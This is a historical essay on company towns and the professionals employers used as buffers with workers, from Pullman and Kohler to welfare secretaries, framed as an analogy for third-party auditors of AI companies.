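# Independent professionals in model company towns and third-party auditors of AI

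## The Pullman strike and the problem of one company holding all the power

A company town is a settlement where the main employer also owns most of the housing and shops. Such towns spread with industry through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, especially around mines, lumber mills and textile mills, where a firm that wanted workers often had to house them first. Catalonia alone had around a hundred. The best-known American example is Pullman, Illinois, which a maker of railway sleeping cars built south of Chicago in the early 1880s. The Pullman strike followed in 1894. After it, employers who still wanted company towns hired outside professionals to plan them, hoping they would act as buffers between capital and labor. Researchers now propose a somewhat similar role for independent auditors, between AI companies and the people their systems affect.

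Many company towns were little more than camps. A model town was a company town planned to show that good housing and amenities improve life and work. The National Park Service's historic study of Pullman starts its history of model towns with New Lanark, a Scottish cotton-mill village founded in 1785, whose owners built housing and schools to limit illness, crime and misery among the mill hands. Titus Salt opened Saltaire, in Yorkshire, in 1853, with running water, gas and a privy in every backyard. He also kept the town out of the neighbouring municipality's control, allowed no pubs, and banned swearing and political demonstrations in the park. This mixture is called paternalism, an employer's direct control of workers' lives outside work, justified as being for their good. The benefits depended on the owner's will. At New Lanark, the partners of the mills' manager, Robert Owen, thought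 his schools and libraries too expensive, and the programme continued because Owen and his supporters managed to buy the village.

### One owner

George Pullman's company ran its sleeping cars on about three quarters of the country's railway mileage, according to *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, a chapter of the report that President Grover Cleveland's United States Strike Commission wrote after the strike. In 1880 the company bought 500 acres and built its works there, along with a hotel, an arcade of shops, churches and brick tenements. About 8,200 people lived there by September 1884.

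The economist Richard T. Ely spent ten days in the town for *Harper's* magazine, and much of his article, *Pullman* (1885), was praise. Even the cheapest flats had water and gas. Wages matched those in the neighbourhood, and about seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of Hyde Park, the surrounding township. But no private person owned any land in the town. The library charged three dollars a year. The one church building stood empty because no denomination could pay the rent, and the company had turned down an offer of $2,000 a year from the Presbyterians.

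In *The Strike at Pullman*, their testimony to the federal investigators, George Pullman and Thomas Wickes said that the company had set rents to return 6 percent on its investment, but that the actual return was about 4.5 percent for several years and then 3.82 percent. Ely gives some reason to treat these figures with caution. He describes a five-room cottage that rented for $17 a month on an estimated cost of $1,700, which is 12 percent a year before taxes and repairs. The estimated cost included the profit charged by the company's own brickyards and carpenter shops, and the company valued its land at $5,000 an acre after buying most of it for under $200 an acre. A modest return on a valuation like that could be a large return on the money spent. George Pullman told the investigators that he was counting "actual investment", but it is unclear whether that meant the same valuation.

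### Wages fall, rents stay

The depression of 1893 stopped orders for railway cars. George Pullman said in the Pullman Company's statement to the United States Strike Commission that the workforce at Pullman had fallen from 5,816 men to about 2,000 by November. He then bid for contracts at or below cost to bring men back, and cut wages to make the bids possible. The commission found in *The Pullman Strike* that the cuts averaged about 25 percent between September 1893 and May 1894. The company did not reduce rents or the salaries of its officers, managers or superintendents.

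Suppose a household earned $50 a month and paid $15 in rent, which was 30 percent of its pay and left $35 for food, fuel and everything else. If its pay was cut by 25 percent, to $37.50, and the rent stayed the same, rent would take 40 percent of its pay. The household would have $22.50 left, more than a third less than before. If the rent had also fallen by a quarter, to $11.25, it would still have taken 30 percent. These numbers are close to the real ones. By Wickes's figures, the average shop employee earned about $51 a month in the year before the cuts, and Ely had found most rents between $14 and $25.

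It is hard to tell whether the rents were too high to begin with. The Strike Commission thought they were 20 to 25 percent higher than rents for similar rooms in Chicago and nearby towns, but its comparison left out the sewers and attractive surroundings that tenants also got. Nine years earlier, Ely had guessed as a visitor that they were about three fifths of Chicago's. Even a fair rent would have squeezed the family in the same way once it stayed fixed while the wage fell.

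The company answered that wages and rents were unrelated. It argued that the slump forced it to cut wages, but that it had no reason to cut rents when it was earning 3.82 percent as a landlord. Its managers kept separate accounts for everything and left the shops' losses in the shops' account. This was good bookkeeping, but the company's tenants had to pay their rent out of reduced wages. The shops did lose money, and Wickes put the loss at $52,069 on the contracts the company won between August 1893 and May 1894. According to the Strike Commission's figures, the company as a whole had a surplus of nearly $25 million and raised its annual dividends by $360,000 over roughly the same period.

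### Nobody to appeal to

A tenant who wanted to complain faced a landlord who was also the employer and could end the lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason. Tenants could move out, and George Pullman noted that only a third of the shop employees rented from him. But the Strike Commission found this choice less free than it looked, because workers believed the company favoured its tenants when work was slack and feared for their jobs if they left while company houses stood empty.

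Local government did little to check the company's power. Pullman was legally part of Hyde Park, and later of Chicago. The company said it held no municipal powers, but Ely found that the Hyde Park clerk and treasurer and nearly every member of the school board were company officers. The town had no newspaper. After a Baptist minister spoke up for an evicted family, his congregation gradually left. When some of the men proposed a mutual insurance fund against accidents, the authorities discouraged the idea until it was abandoned.

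A union was the obvious channel left to Pullman workers, and in March 1894 large numbers of them joined the American Railway Union, a new union open to white railway employees of every trade. The company refused to negotiate with it. The United States Strike Commission wrote in *The American Railway Union* that under this policy a worker could "work or quit on the terms offered".

The one professional at Pullman whose job was to help workers in trouble was a physician, whom the company paid by the year to treat injured employees. He also had to get a written statement from the patient about the cause of the injury. He usually urged the patient to accept whatever settlement the company offered and testified for the company if the patient sued. The Strike Commission had no evidence that he had ever abused a confidence, but it objected to the arrangement, which it thought was well designed to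 settle claims on the company's terms. The doctor may have been skilled and honest, but the company had hired him, and it received what he learned from patients.

### The strike and what followed

On 7 and 9 May 1894 a committee of about forty workers met Wickes. He promised to investigate their complaints about the shops himself, but not those about wages. George Pullman joined them, said that a return to the old wages was impossible, and offered to let the men inspect the contracts and the books. In *The Pullman Strike and Boycott*, a statement to the union's convention that June, the strikers said the company then dismissed two members of the grievance committee a day after Wickes and Pullman had guaranteed them immunity. The workers walked out on 11 May, against the advice of the union's leaders. Nobody took up the offer to inspect the books, which Wickes blamed on the speed of the strike.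 The offer would in any case have let the workers see the records while leaving the decision about wages with the company.

The company laid off the 600 employees who had not joined the strike and shut the works until August. The Civic Federation of Chicago, a body of prominent citizens, twice urged arbitration, but the company replied that there was nothing to arbitrate. George Pullman later said he knew for a fact that the shops were losing money, and that he could not submit the question of whether to keep running at a loss "to the opinion of any third party".

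In June the union's members across the country refused to handle Pullman cars. *The Strike of 1894*, from the National Park Service, describes how quickly the dispute spread beyond the town. The boycott crippled rail traffic. An association of 24 railroads encouraged managers to couple Pullman cars to mail cars so that the boycott would also hold up the mail. The federal government obtained an injunction and sent troops over the objections of the governor of Illinois. Dozens of people died in fighting around the Chicago rail yards. By mid-July the boycott had collapsed and the union was defeated.

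President Cleveland's United States Strike Commission criticised both sides. It thought the union had been wrong to admit car builders as railway workers, a mistake that drew the union into a ruinous sympathy strike. Its main finding was that conditions at Pullman let the management "fix wages and rents absolutely" and suppress the independence from which unions and arbitration develop. As a remedy, its *Report from the Commission to Investigate the Chicago Strike* (1895) advised employers to give reasons for wage cuts and to consult labor "at proper times", but employers could ignore this advice.

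A court did issue an order that bound the company, but on other grounds. The Attorney General of Illinois argued that a corporation chartered to make railway cars had no power to own a town. The company replied that it could not attract skilled men without houses. No tenant was a party to the case. In October 1898 the state's Supreme Court sided with the Attorney General, ruling that private builders would have supplied the houses so close to Chicago, and that a town whose streets, schools and homes all belonged to one corporation was contrary to good public policy. George Pullman had died the year before. The company obtained more time and sold most of the town in 1907, thirteen years after the strike, giving residents the first option to buy.

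### Two critics of benevolence

Ely had seen the danger while the town was still prospering. He called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism", and he did not doubt that the intentions were good. But he objected that no class of people is fit to hold unlimited power, because under pressure they will abuse it and may not notice. The depression of 1893 put the company under that pressure. Ely wanted residents to have a share in running the town, and he pointed to Guise, in France, where committees elected by the workers managed the housing of Jean-Baptiste Godin's iron foundry.

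Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, wrote about the strike after trying to mediate in it. She belonged to neither side and had no power over either. According to the Library of America's introduction to *A Modern Lear* (2022), people in her own circle called her a traitor to her class, and the workers lost patience with her for not taking up their cause.

In the speech, which she first gave within two years of the strike, Addams compared George Pullman to King Lear, who gave lavishly but could not understand a daughter with a mind of her own. She granted that Pullman was unusually generous, but thought he assumed he knew what his men needed and denied them the organisation through which they could have told him. Because the town also had to earn a return, "the rents became statical and the wages competitive", and neither was based on need. Addams thought his generosity made this worse,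 because a man sure of his own goodness stops listening. She believed all philanthropic employers had the same ideal in mind, so a kinder Pullman would not have answered her complaint. A defender could reasonably point to the sound houses and the low death rate, and nearly all the skilled workers Ely talked to on his visit were fairly well satisfied with their earnings. Addams and Ely did not dispute these comforts, but asked who could change the terms if they became bad.

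### The counterpart in AI

People who depend on AI systems rarely have as few options as a Pullman tenant did, but some of them face a comparable gap. A developer is a company that builds an AI system. A deployer is an organisation that uses one, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. Affected users are the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions, whether or not they chose it. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. The employer may not know how the system produced the applicant's score, and the developer, which is best placed to find out, has no dealings with the applicant.

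An audit examines the systems or claims of a firm, called the audited party, against a standard. In a first-party audit, the firm examines itself. In a second-party audit, a business partner examines it, as when an employer tests screening software it is buying. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside the firm and its suppliers and has no part in the sale of its products. Even a third-party auditor sees only what the firm agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, describes a basic level at which auditors typically get a few weeks, access to several versions of a model through the interface programmers use, and a limited amount of non-public information.

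A third-party auditor is separate from the company it audits, but that company often pays for the audit. Employers also paid the professionals they brought into company towns, so payment alone cannot distinguish the two groups. Any difference must lie in who appoints them, who receives their findings, who can dismiss them, and who can act on the findings. Could any realistic combination of these arrangements let an independent auditor do for affected users what nobody at Pullman could do for a tenant?

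## Architects and planners as buffers between employer and workers

Until about 1900, owners and company engineers laid out most American company towns, in whatever pattern suited the works. Over the next two decades architects, landscape architects and town planners took over the job. The historian Margaret Crawford explains why in *The "New" Company Town*, an essay in Harpman and Supcoff's *Settlement Patterns* (1999). She writes that social reformers wanted to mediate between capital and labor, and that designers who hoped to raise the standing of their professions allied themselves with the reformers. Employers had learned from the Pullman strike that too much personal control over workers' lives was dangerous, so they brought in independent professionals to build the towns, hoping they "would act as buffers between capital and labor".

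A buffer here is a professional or body placed between a powerful party and the people who depend on it, to make decisions or handle grievances that the powerful party would otherwise handle itself. A planner could make some decisions in place of an employer, such as where the streets ran, how large the lots were and what the houses looked like. Crawford's account does not describe planners having any say over wages, rents or evictions, which the Pullman workers had complained about.

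### What the reformers said and what the historian added

Crawford has good evidence that reformers were alarmed. She quotes a group of social workers, philanthropists and professors who told *The Survey*, a social work journal, in 1911 that "actual class warfare exists in the United States" and that the conditions behind it had to change. Reformers who thought architects were the remedy are harder to find. Crawford names Richard Ely and Jane Addams as the intellectuals who expressed the reformers' middle position, but neither had asked for rule by experts, and both wanted the workers to have a say of their own.

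The sentence about buffers is Crawford's own summary. She cites no source for it and quotes no employer who said he had hired an architect for that purpose. Griskavich (2014), in *From Mill Gates to Magic City*, a thesis on the steel town of Gary, Indiana, gives a similar account of the reformers, in which they persuaded large corporations to look for a "middle ground" after violent strikes. But she says corporate heads liked the resulting programmes because they promised loyal workers and no unions, which is different from wanting a go-between.

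Other employers also seem to have been motivated more by control or profit. *Capital's Utopia*, a history of Vandergrift, Pennsylvania, describes an iron and steel company that ended a bitter labor dispute by bringing in replacement workers. In 1895 it hired the Olmsted firm, the country's leading landscape architects, to design a town because it wanted more control over its workers at home as well as in the factory. Jared Torrance, who founded a model industrial town in California in 1912, expected a man with clean air and a good home to do better work. "It is not charity, but mighty good business," he said in a speech quoted in PBS SoCal's *Torrance at 100* (2012). There is plenty of evidence that employers wanted loyalty, steady labor and fewer strikes. It is reasonable to infer that they also wanted someone to stand between them and their workers, but there is less evidence for this.

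### Atterbury's case for the expert

In *Model Towns in America* (Scribner's Magazine, 1912), the architect Grosvenor Atterbury made the case for experts. He was then working on Forest Hills Gardens, a suburb in Queens, New York, that the Russell Sage Foundation was building to demonstrate good planning. Atterbury admitted that American model towns had such a poor record that one might define them as "failures". He thought their aims were sound and blamed their methods. Most founders had tried to cure the evils of unplanned growth through paternalism, which he believed Americans reject whether it comes from a philanthropist or a company. He thought they would eagerly accept the same improvements on fair commercial terms.

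Atterbury's alternative was collective planning, in which one body buys, designs, develops and controls the whole site. He used lot widths to illustrate the saving. An ordinary developer sells each lot to a different buyer, who may build badly, so the developer makes the lots wide enough to protect the neighbours from the worst house the rules allow. Atterbury compared this margin to the extra material that building rules require to allow for poor workmanship. If one designer places all the houses, the margin is unnecessary, and he estimated that the average lot could then be 20 percent narrower while every house was better off.

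A street with 500 feet of frontage would fit 20 houses on lots 25 feet wide, or 25 houses on lots 20 feet wide. With the narrower lots, each household would pay for less land. The households would also share the designer's fee. Atterbury pointed out that a poor man could not hire a designer on his own, and thought this was why a poor man's house was often a worse investment than a rich man's.

He called the usual street, where each owner builds as he likes, "pure democracy in town-planning", and preferred the one that "a beneficent monarchy" would arrange. At Forest Hills, he wrote, the foundation was "a kind of educational oligarchy" whose control would gradually pass to the lot owners. One scheme there already gave them a vote. The owners around a block could lease the land in the middle as a private park and gardens, and a majority could vote to give up the lease. The company would then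 take the land back, put a street through it and sell the rest, first offering each owner the piece behind his own lot.

Atterbury argued for using experts on grounds of cost, health and beauty, and did not describe architects as mediators or buffers. He mentioned strikes only in passing, and left open whether bad housing caused them. He insisted that a model town had to pay its way, since nobody would copy one that depended on charity. This condition affected Forest Hills, which, as Crawford notes, the foundation first intended for people of modest means. Land so close to Manhattan was expensive and the foundation needed a 3 percent return, so it passed the costs on to buyers, and the suburb became an upper-middle-class enclave.

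### Would experts bring peace?

Together, the employers' hope and Atterbury's reasoning form an argument, though neither he nor Crawford sets it out in steps. When an employer directly controls his workers' homes, the workers resent it and eventually revolt. Experts follow the standards of their profession and do not simply carry out an employer's wishes. An employer who wants peace should therefore let experts decide how the town is built.

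Atterbury himself named Hopedale, Massachusetts, as apparently one of the best model towns in the country, though an industrial corporation had developed and controlled it for many years. This counts against the claim that direct control breeds revolt, for which Pullman is the obvious evidence. Workers also revolted where the employer had planned no model town. Mullin and Kotval's *William Wood, The American Woolen Company and the Creation of a Model Mill Village* describes the 1912 strike in the textile city of Lawrence, Massachusetts. The state had cut the working week from 56 hours to 54, and the mills reduced take-home pay to match. Most of the workers lived in overcrowded tenements, with six to eight people in a small two-bedroom unit, and Mullin and Kotval think that years of this had added to their anger.

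Pay cuts set off the strikes at both Pullman and Lawrence, although the two towns had very different housing. Company housing made the cut at Pullman worse, but an employer could give up its houses and still face a strike over pay.

Experts do serve a standard to some extent. The large corporations that sponsored the new towns usually chose nationally known designers, who wanted the whole country to accept common norms of good design. The planner John Nolen drew up more than 25 company-town plans, for places as different as New England textile villages and Arizona copper camps. A planner with that many clients would probably be hurt less by losing one than a company engineer would be by losing his job. But a planner known for siding with workers against one employer would still have had to seek his next commission from other employers.

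An architect's professional standards might rule out any compromise on rooflines and street widths without covering what should happen to a tenant's rent when wages fell. Architects were usually outsiders who knew little about the industry or the place. They also had to compete with firms such as Sears, Roebuck, which sold simple houses for under $400, and Crawford says that they fell back on their most secure skill, aesthetics.

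Crawford is cautious about the designers' independence. She writes that the role of mediator let architects claim "at least rhetorical independence" from the wealthy clients they had always served. Employers still financed the work. According to Mullin and Kotval, the designers also had instructions to help their clients create a culture in which residents would become stable, loyal and committed to the company's purposes. Even if a designer carried out those instructions honestly and well, the employer would benefit most.

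### Who could overrule the planner

In 1913, a year after his article appeared, Atterbury applied his ideas to a company town. He designed Indian Hill for the Norton Company of Worcester, Massachusetts, which was beginning to have labor problems. His design had colonial cottages, tree-lined streets and a town square, and Crawford considers it the first full example of the new kind of company town. The company built only part of it, which she describes as the usual outcome. Designers planned parks, playgrounds and community buildings, but companies built the houses and shops and "little else".

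Some companies built amenities. Shawsheen, the village that the American Woolen Company built near Lawrence, had a theatre, tennis courts and a stadium with 5,000 seats. But the company still made the decisions. Its president, William Wood, forbade fences, kept porches away from the street and sent all the washing to a central laundry because he disliked the look of clothes lines. His personal assistant supervised the project day to day. Shawsheen had the garden-city landscaping and careful architecture of the professionally designed towns, but Wood controlled it in almost as much detail as George Pullman had controlled Pullman.

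At Fairfield, Alabama, another firm stood between the employer and the planner. U.S. Steel wanted a town beside its new works, and according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, a Birmingham developer named Robert Jemison Jr. formed a separate land company in 1909 to build it. Jemison's company hired the planner, George Miller, who designed a range of bungalows in a park-like setting with the architect William Leslie Walton, though the business district looked like any other small town's. This arrangement did not bring the workers any closer to the planner, and the developer had good reason to please U.S. Steel, because its works gave people a reason to live in the town. The town was even called Corey at first, after the steel company's president.

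In Torrance, a town between Los Angeles and its harbor, a famous designer drew the plans, but the company's general manager let the contracts. Jared Torrance wanted the town to be a refuge for workers and capitalists alike from the labor conflict in Los Angeles, where a bomb had destroyed the *Los Angeles Times* building in 1910. He paid $10,000 for a plan by Frederick Law Olmsted Jr., the son of Central Park's designer, and engaged the modernist architect Irving Gill to design the buildings. In *The Birth of a City*, an account he dictated in 1916, Torrance recalled that the company had also made a former Edison Company engineer its general manager.

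Olmsted had proposed gently curving streets, plazas and public areas. Crawford writes that the developer's engineers objected to the cost and the wasted land, and eliminated them. The broad parkway that Olmsted lined up with a distant mountain is still there. The engineers may have been right about the cost, since the town was about to enter a slump. But Olmsted could not insist on a public square that the developer did not want to pay for, and the future residents, who would have used it, had no part in the decision.

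Walter Kohler, whose company made plumbing fixtures in Wisconsin, hired the German-born planner Werner Hegemann and the landscape designer Elbert Peets in 1916 to plan a village next to his factory. He then fired them for inaccurate scheduling and cost overruns, according to SAH Archipedia's *Kohler Village*, and an engineer who had helped with the drawings oversaw construction. These are ordinary reasons for ending a contract, but Kohler could have fired a planner just as easily for defending the residents, and the residents could not have stopped him.

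The English garden cities, whose winding roads and cottage groups American designers copied, had put some limits on the owner. Frederic Howe described Letchworth, the first of them, in the same issue of Scribner's Magazine as Atterbury's article. The company that owned Letchworth had agreed to pay its shareholders no more than 5 percent and to use any rise in the value of the land for the community. After seven years the land had risen in value by $660,000 more than the company had spent on roads, water, sewers and other works. At Gary, the gain went to the town's promoters. A rule like Letchworth's would bind a company whoever its planner was. Crawford lists cooperative ownership among the more radical parts of the original garden-city idea, but she finds mainly the garden city's style of planning in the American company towns.

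### Buying and refusing houses

Crawford thinks workers gained some influence over the new towns as customers. Employers began to finance houses for sale because they wanted skilled workers to settle and wanted to show that they were not paternalistic. They had to build houses that workers would buy, so they held informal surveys and meetings, and architects had to start finding out what workers liked. Workers showed their preferences most clearly by what they bought, and Crawford concludes that they became "the final arbiters of a town's design and success".

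Her best example is Gill's houses at Torrance. Gill designed cubes with concrete floors and no ornament, which he saw as a liberation from drudgery and clutter. Buyers thought the houses looked like the town's factories, some of which he had also designed. They wanted California bungalows with plenty of detail, which they associated with comfort and the upper middle class. Gill had thought carefully about what was good for workers, but the workers disagreed and got their way.

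In *Architect before his time*, the San Diego newspaper columnist Michael Good gives another explanation for what happened to Gill. He says the men building Torrance called Gill to a meeting in 1913 and attacked his designs because simpler houses meant less work for them. If he is right, some of the pressure came from people protecting their jobs. The houses also went on sale at a bad time. In *The Story of Torrance, as Dictated by Its Founder*, Jared Torrance says that sales were approaching $1 million when the panic of 1913 ended the campaign. In 1914 the main employer cut its workforce from about 500 to fewer than 50 within 90 days. By 1916 the company was building another hundred bungalows and expected to rent out most of them because nobody wanted to buy property.

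Poor sales in those years are therefore weak evidence about Gill's taste. But the company did switch to bungalows, which fits Crawford's account and Good's equally well. On either account, people other than the architect and developer had some effect on what the company built.

This influence had narrow limits, and at Torrance it did not extend to workers of colour, because deed restrictions barred nonwhite people from buying or renting outside one corner of the town. Jared Torrance himself said that some of the racial restrictions trod "pretty hard on the toes of the Constitution".

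Even a white worker with savings could use this power only over things that came with the house. Someone who disliked a concrete floor could choose a different house, but could not use the purchase to bargain over next year's wages. The power also lasted only until the sale, while the worker could still walk away and the company had to take account of that. Afterwards the worker had a mortgage to pay and a house to lose, often in a place with one main employer. Kohler's workers ran into this problem in the 1930s.

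### The strike at Kohler

Kohler was a fair test of the hope that professional design would bring peace between employer and workers. According to the Wisconsin Labor History Society, Walter Kohler had decided by 1912 to follow the English garden cities but let his employees buy their homes. After dismissing Hegemann and Peets, he kept the architect Richard Philipp, who designed the buildings to look like an English village, and in 1925 he hired the Olmsted firm to plan two more residential areas. The village had a wooded park with an outdoor theatre, a recreation hall and a handsome dormitory for single men. A nonprofit building and loan association offered mortgages. Critics on the left nevertheless accused Kohler of paternalism.

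The Depression cut the workers' pay, but the company kept deducting mortgage payments from it, much as Pullman had done with rent. Some workers formed a union under the American Federation of Labor, then the country's main union federation. In September 1933 the company helped set up a rival company union, and months of talks with the independent union led nowhere. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Kohler Strike*, Walter Kohler accepted his workers' right to organise but would not let any one union bargain for all of them. The strike began on 16 July 1934. The strikers demanded recognition of their union and also wanted smaller mortgage deductions.

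The violence began after pickets turned back a carload of coal. The strikers had agreed to let coal through because the village got its water from a pumping plant that ran on the factory's steam. *Labor Paradise Lost*, *Time* magazine's report on the strike, describes how the village president swore in 75 special deputies to bring the coal in, and then 300 more. On 27 July strikers broke the factory's windows and threw rocks, and the deputies used tear gas and then guns, killing two strikers and wounding 47. The governor sent in the National Guard the next day.

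The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, tried to settle the dispute and held a hearing with the company and both unions, as the Wisconsin Historical Society records. No planner or architect took part in the effort. Most of the workers eventually accepted the company's union. The federation's supporters kept picketing until 1941, and a second strike lasted from 1954 to 1960.

Professionals designed the village of Kohler, but it still had a deadly strike, so good planning was not enough to guarantee peace. The strike does not show that planning had no effect, partly because few of the strikers lived in the village. Most of them, and both of the men who died, lived in the nearby city of Sheboygan. Only a tenth of the company's workers lived in the village, and more than half of its residents were company officials, superintendents and office staff. *Time* reported that most of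 the employees who lived there openly sided with Walter Kohler and petitioned to return to work on the old terms.

The village's residents stayed loyal, which an admirer could take as evidence that it had worked. A sceptic could answer that officials and office staff would probably have stayed loyal anywhere, and that those who had bought houses had more to lose. Kohler alone is not enough to separate these explanations. That would require comparing similar workers in planned and unplanned towns, preferably in the same industry and after similar pay cuts. Shawsheen would not help much either, because its houses were mainly for executives, managers and office staff, while most of the mill hands commuted by train or trolley.

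Historians disagree about whether such schemes won workers over. The notes to *Designing Obedience* (1998), a study of the buildings that employers provided for workers' welfare, cite some who consider the programmes a success, some who find that they had little effect, and some who think workers accepted them only in part. Even if the programmes did make workers more loyal, that would not make the planners good buffers. Residents who like their houses may complain less, but those with a serious complaint still need somebody who can do something about it.

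### Why employers stopped building them

Planned company towns were most common during the First World War, when government agencies also built housing for war workers. Designers produced more than 40 of these towns in about twenty years. By the end of the 1920s, Crawford writes, the type was "all but dead". Employers had less and less reason to pay for the work of planners and architects, even though that work was getting better.

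Employers had assumed that workers could not afford their own houses, but this became less true in the prosperous 1920s. A worker who could buy a used Ford on credit also no longer had to shop at the company store or live in a company house, and could look for jobs further away. After 1929 companies were short of money, and housing and welfare programmes were among the first things they gave up.

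President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal removed much of employers' remaining motive for providing housing. His administration attacked company housing, beginning with its codes for the cotton-textile and coal industries, and urged employers to pay higher wages instead. Federal mortgage insurance helped many working-class families to borrow without their employer's help. In 1935 the Wagner Act guaranteed workers the right to bargain collectively, and union membership tripled over the next eight years. Many companies had built towns to keep unions out, and they abandoned their housing programmes once this had failed.

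A car or an insured mortgage made it easier for a worker to leave, and a union could negotiate over wages, which no architect had been able to do. Some of the designers, including Peets, whom Walter Kohler had fired, and Nolen, took work from the federal government, which had begun to build towns itself. By the 1950s most companies that owned workers' housing had begun to sell it to the occupants at greatly reduced prices.

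## Welfare secretaries and personnel managers as go-betweens

Architects and planners finished their work on a company town once it was built. Some employers also wanted somebody to deal with their workers every day, and from the 1890s they began to hire welfare secretaries. A welfare secretary, also called a social secretary or welfare manager, was employed by the firm to look after its workers' comfort, health, recreation and education. The work included lunch rooms, washrooms, cooking classes, libraries and visits to the sick. Welfare secretaries served in city factories and department stores as well as in mill towns.

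### What employers wanted from the post

In March 1904 the National Civic Federation, which promoted better relations between employers and workers, hosted a meeting at a New York hotel where employers and their welfare secretaries compared experiences. Company executives made up almost all of the federation's welfare department. The department's secretary, Gertrude Beeks, described the welfare manager's job in her preface to the federation's *Conference on Welfare Work* (1904). Beeks wrote that a welfare manager needed tact, patience and a knowledge of industry. He had to get the superintendents' approval for each project in advance and "in no way interfere with the authority of the superintendents", who kept control of labor and discipline.

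These limits ruled out much of what a worker might want from a go-between. Beeks wrote that steady work, fair wages and reasonable hours mattered more than any welfare programme, but she gave the welfare manager no say over them. She thought employee committees were useful mainly for advice and for arousing interest. She also warned employers not to expect welfare work to prevent a strike against unjust conditions.

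Some employers did want something closer to mediation. Diana Hirschler, of Filene's department store in Boston, told the conference that the firm had wanted "an impartial person" to see that conditions were just, and also someone to make the staff more efficient. She spent her first three months as a floor manager, learning how the store worked and gaining people's confidence, while nobody mentioned her other role. At a New York department store, Isabelle Nye's employer introduced her to the department heads as his personal representative, and she found that the staff regarded her with suspicion.

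The suspicion was reasonable, because what workers told a welfare department could reach the head of the company. H. H. Vreeland, who chaired the conference, was president of the New York City Railway Company, which had about 15,000 employees. His foremen had to report every case of illness. A doctor then visited, and reported periodically to Vreeland on how the employees' families were living. If a family had no food or fuel, the doctor could get permission to help that same night. Vreeland said the company's benefit association also told him by morning of any dissatisfaction in the city. This system got families help quickly, but it also gave employees good reason to hide grievances against the company from the doctor.

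The economist William Tolman described a related profession in *The Social Engineer*. He argued that employers in large firms had lost personal contact with their workers and needed an expert to tell them how to restore "a point of contact". The social engineer was an outside adviser, but the employer called him in and decided whether to follow his advice. When an employer of 5,000 asked where to begin, Tolman asked whether the men could drink beer on the premises and had anywhere to eat. He recommended a lunch room and a summer shelter, which were probably welcome, but he does not mention asking the men anything. His role was closer to a management consultant's than to a mediator's.

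### Who should choose the secretary

One speaker at the conference, J. E. Stevens, came from a company town where his firm, Ludlow Manufacturing Associates, owned nearly all the buildings, including the church. He was frank about what had gone wrong. The firm employed about 2,000 people, but the library's reading room rarely held more than twenty or twenty-five. Few of the workers he had hoped to attract ate in the restaurant. The greatest success was the men's gymnasium club, which the men had managed themselves from the start. Even there, some members complained that having mill executives on their committees felt like "more mill".

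Stevens asked whether he should hand the work to secretaries trained by the Young Men's Christian Association. C. C. Michener, who ran the association's industrial department, said most workers distrusted a secretary employed by the company. In the association's branches, the company contributed money and sometimes a building, but the branch's board of directors chose the secretary and set his salary. Hirschler objected that employers were still paying. Michener granted that this was technically true in some cases, but said the company's money was only a subscription and the board decided how to spend it.

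Michener's arrangement separated payment from appointment. Workers were still not fully in charge, because a branch's members could include anyone from a railroad's president to its brakemen. The secretaries' work was also narrow. They organised night classes, Bible classes, billiards and baseball, and Michener said that they left sanitation and arbitration to the company. A worker might therefore trust the secretary more but still have nobody to take up a complaint about his foreman.

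Louis Krumbhaar's firm, the Solvay Process Company, had turned down an offer from the association to take over all its welfare work. He thought the firm would lose its sense of responsibility for its workmen, and he doubted that a manufacturer would run his factory the way an outsider told him to. His doubt was reasonable, because an employer may act more readily on the advice of someone he chose himself, although that person also depends on the employer for the job.

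### Lena Harvey and the strike of 1901

The National Cash Register Company had one of the best-known welfare programmes. Its factory was in the city of Dayton, Ohio, not a company town, so its history shows how secure a welfare secretary's position was but not what she could do for a company's tenants. The historian Nikki Mandell's *The Triumph of Personnel Management* traces the programme to 1894, when English agents sent back $50,000 worth of badly made cash registers. The company's president, John Patterson, moved his office to the factory floor to find out what was wrong. The men told him the place was dark, dirty and cold and that they had no clean water to wash in. He had the floor cleaned and put in lockers and clean water.

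In 1897 Patterson hired Lena Harvey, a local missionary, to direct a much larger programme. It included clubs for boys, girls and women, garden contests, a library, rest rooms and visits to employees' homes. Other company officials questioned the cost, but Patterson believed the programme would make workers loyal and enthusiastic. By 1899 he had also signed contracts with more than twenty unions.

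The employees went on strike in 1901, angry at a dictatorial foreman and, Mandell adds, apparently at the welfare programme as well. Patterson gave the foreman a "long vacation" in which to find other work. The strike leaders lost their jobs. When the factory reopened, the company did not invite Harvey back. Patterson mentioned her without naming her at the 1904 conference, saying that a woman in charge of the welfare work had built up a Sunday school from sixty to six hundred "and ran it until the strike occurred".

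Harvey may have lost her post because the workers disliked her programme. Mandell does not report that she took the strikers' side, so her removal is not evidence that Patterson punished her for defending them. If the workers' dislike did lead to her removal, they had some influence over her position, but only by striking, and Patterson still decided who went and who replaced her.

Soon after the strike, Patterson created what Mandell calls the nation's first personnel department, named the Labor Department. He put Charles Carpenter, a former plant superintendent, in charge. Carpenter set systematic policies for hiring, promotion and dismissal, and his department took over the welfare work. The company later expanded the programme with a large dining and meeting hall and a building for films and lectures. Carpenter came from management and had less claim than Harvey to act as a go-between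 for managers and workers. But unlike Harvey's clubs and gardens, his rules dealt with hiring and firing, powers a foreman could abuse.

Many firms never had a specialist of either kind. Eilbirt (1959), in *The Development of Personnel Management in the United States*, cites a federal survey of 431 firms that did some welfare work. Only 141 of them, about a third, had a welfare secretary running that work.

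### What the employer's money bought

Welfare work did make some workplaces much safer and more comfortable. Tolman describes a paint factory where bad drinking water was making the men ill. The firm installed filters at considerable expense, and typhoid disappeared. In the room where men handled dry colours, workers had lasted only five or six months. The firm gave them fresh overclothes every day and made them bathe during paid hours, and Tolman says lead poisoning became "a thing of the past". W. E. C. Nazro reported that nurses at the Plymouth Cordage Company in Massachusetts had dealt with about 750 cases in six months.

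Tolman was promoting his own profession, and he gives no counts of illness before and after. But clean water and washing could plausibly reduce typhoid and lead poisoning. The employer's support also helped, because he could order the filters. An outsider with no access to the factory might never have found out about the water.

In all these cases the employer gained too. Tolman says the paint firm no longer lost experienced men or had to break in new ones, and he presents such care as good business. When the employer also gains, an adviser can accomplish a lot for workers without opposing the person who pays. A request for higher wages is different, because the employer may gain nothing by granting it.

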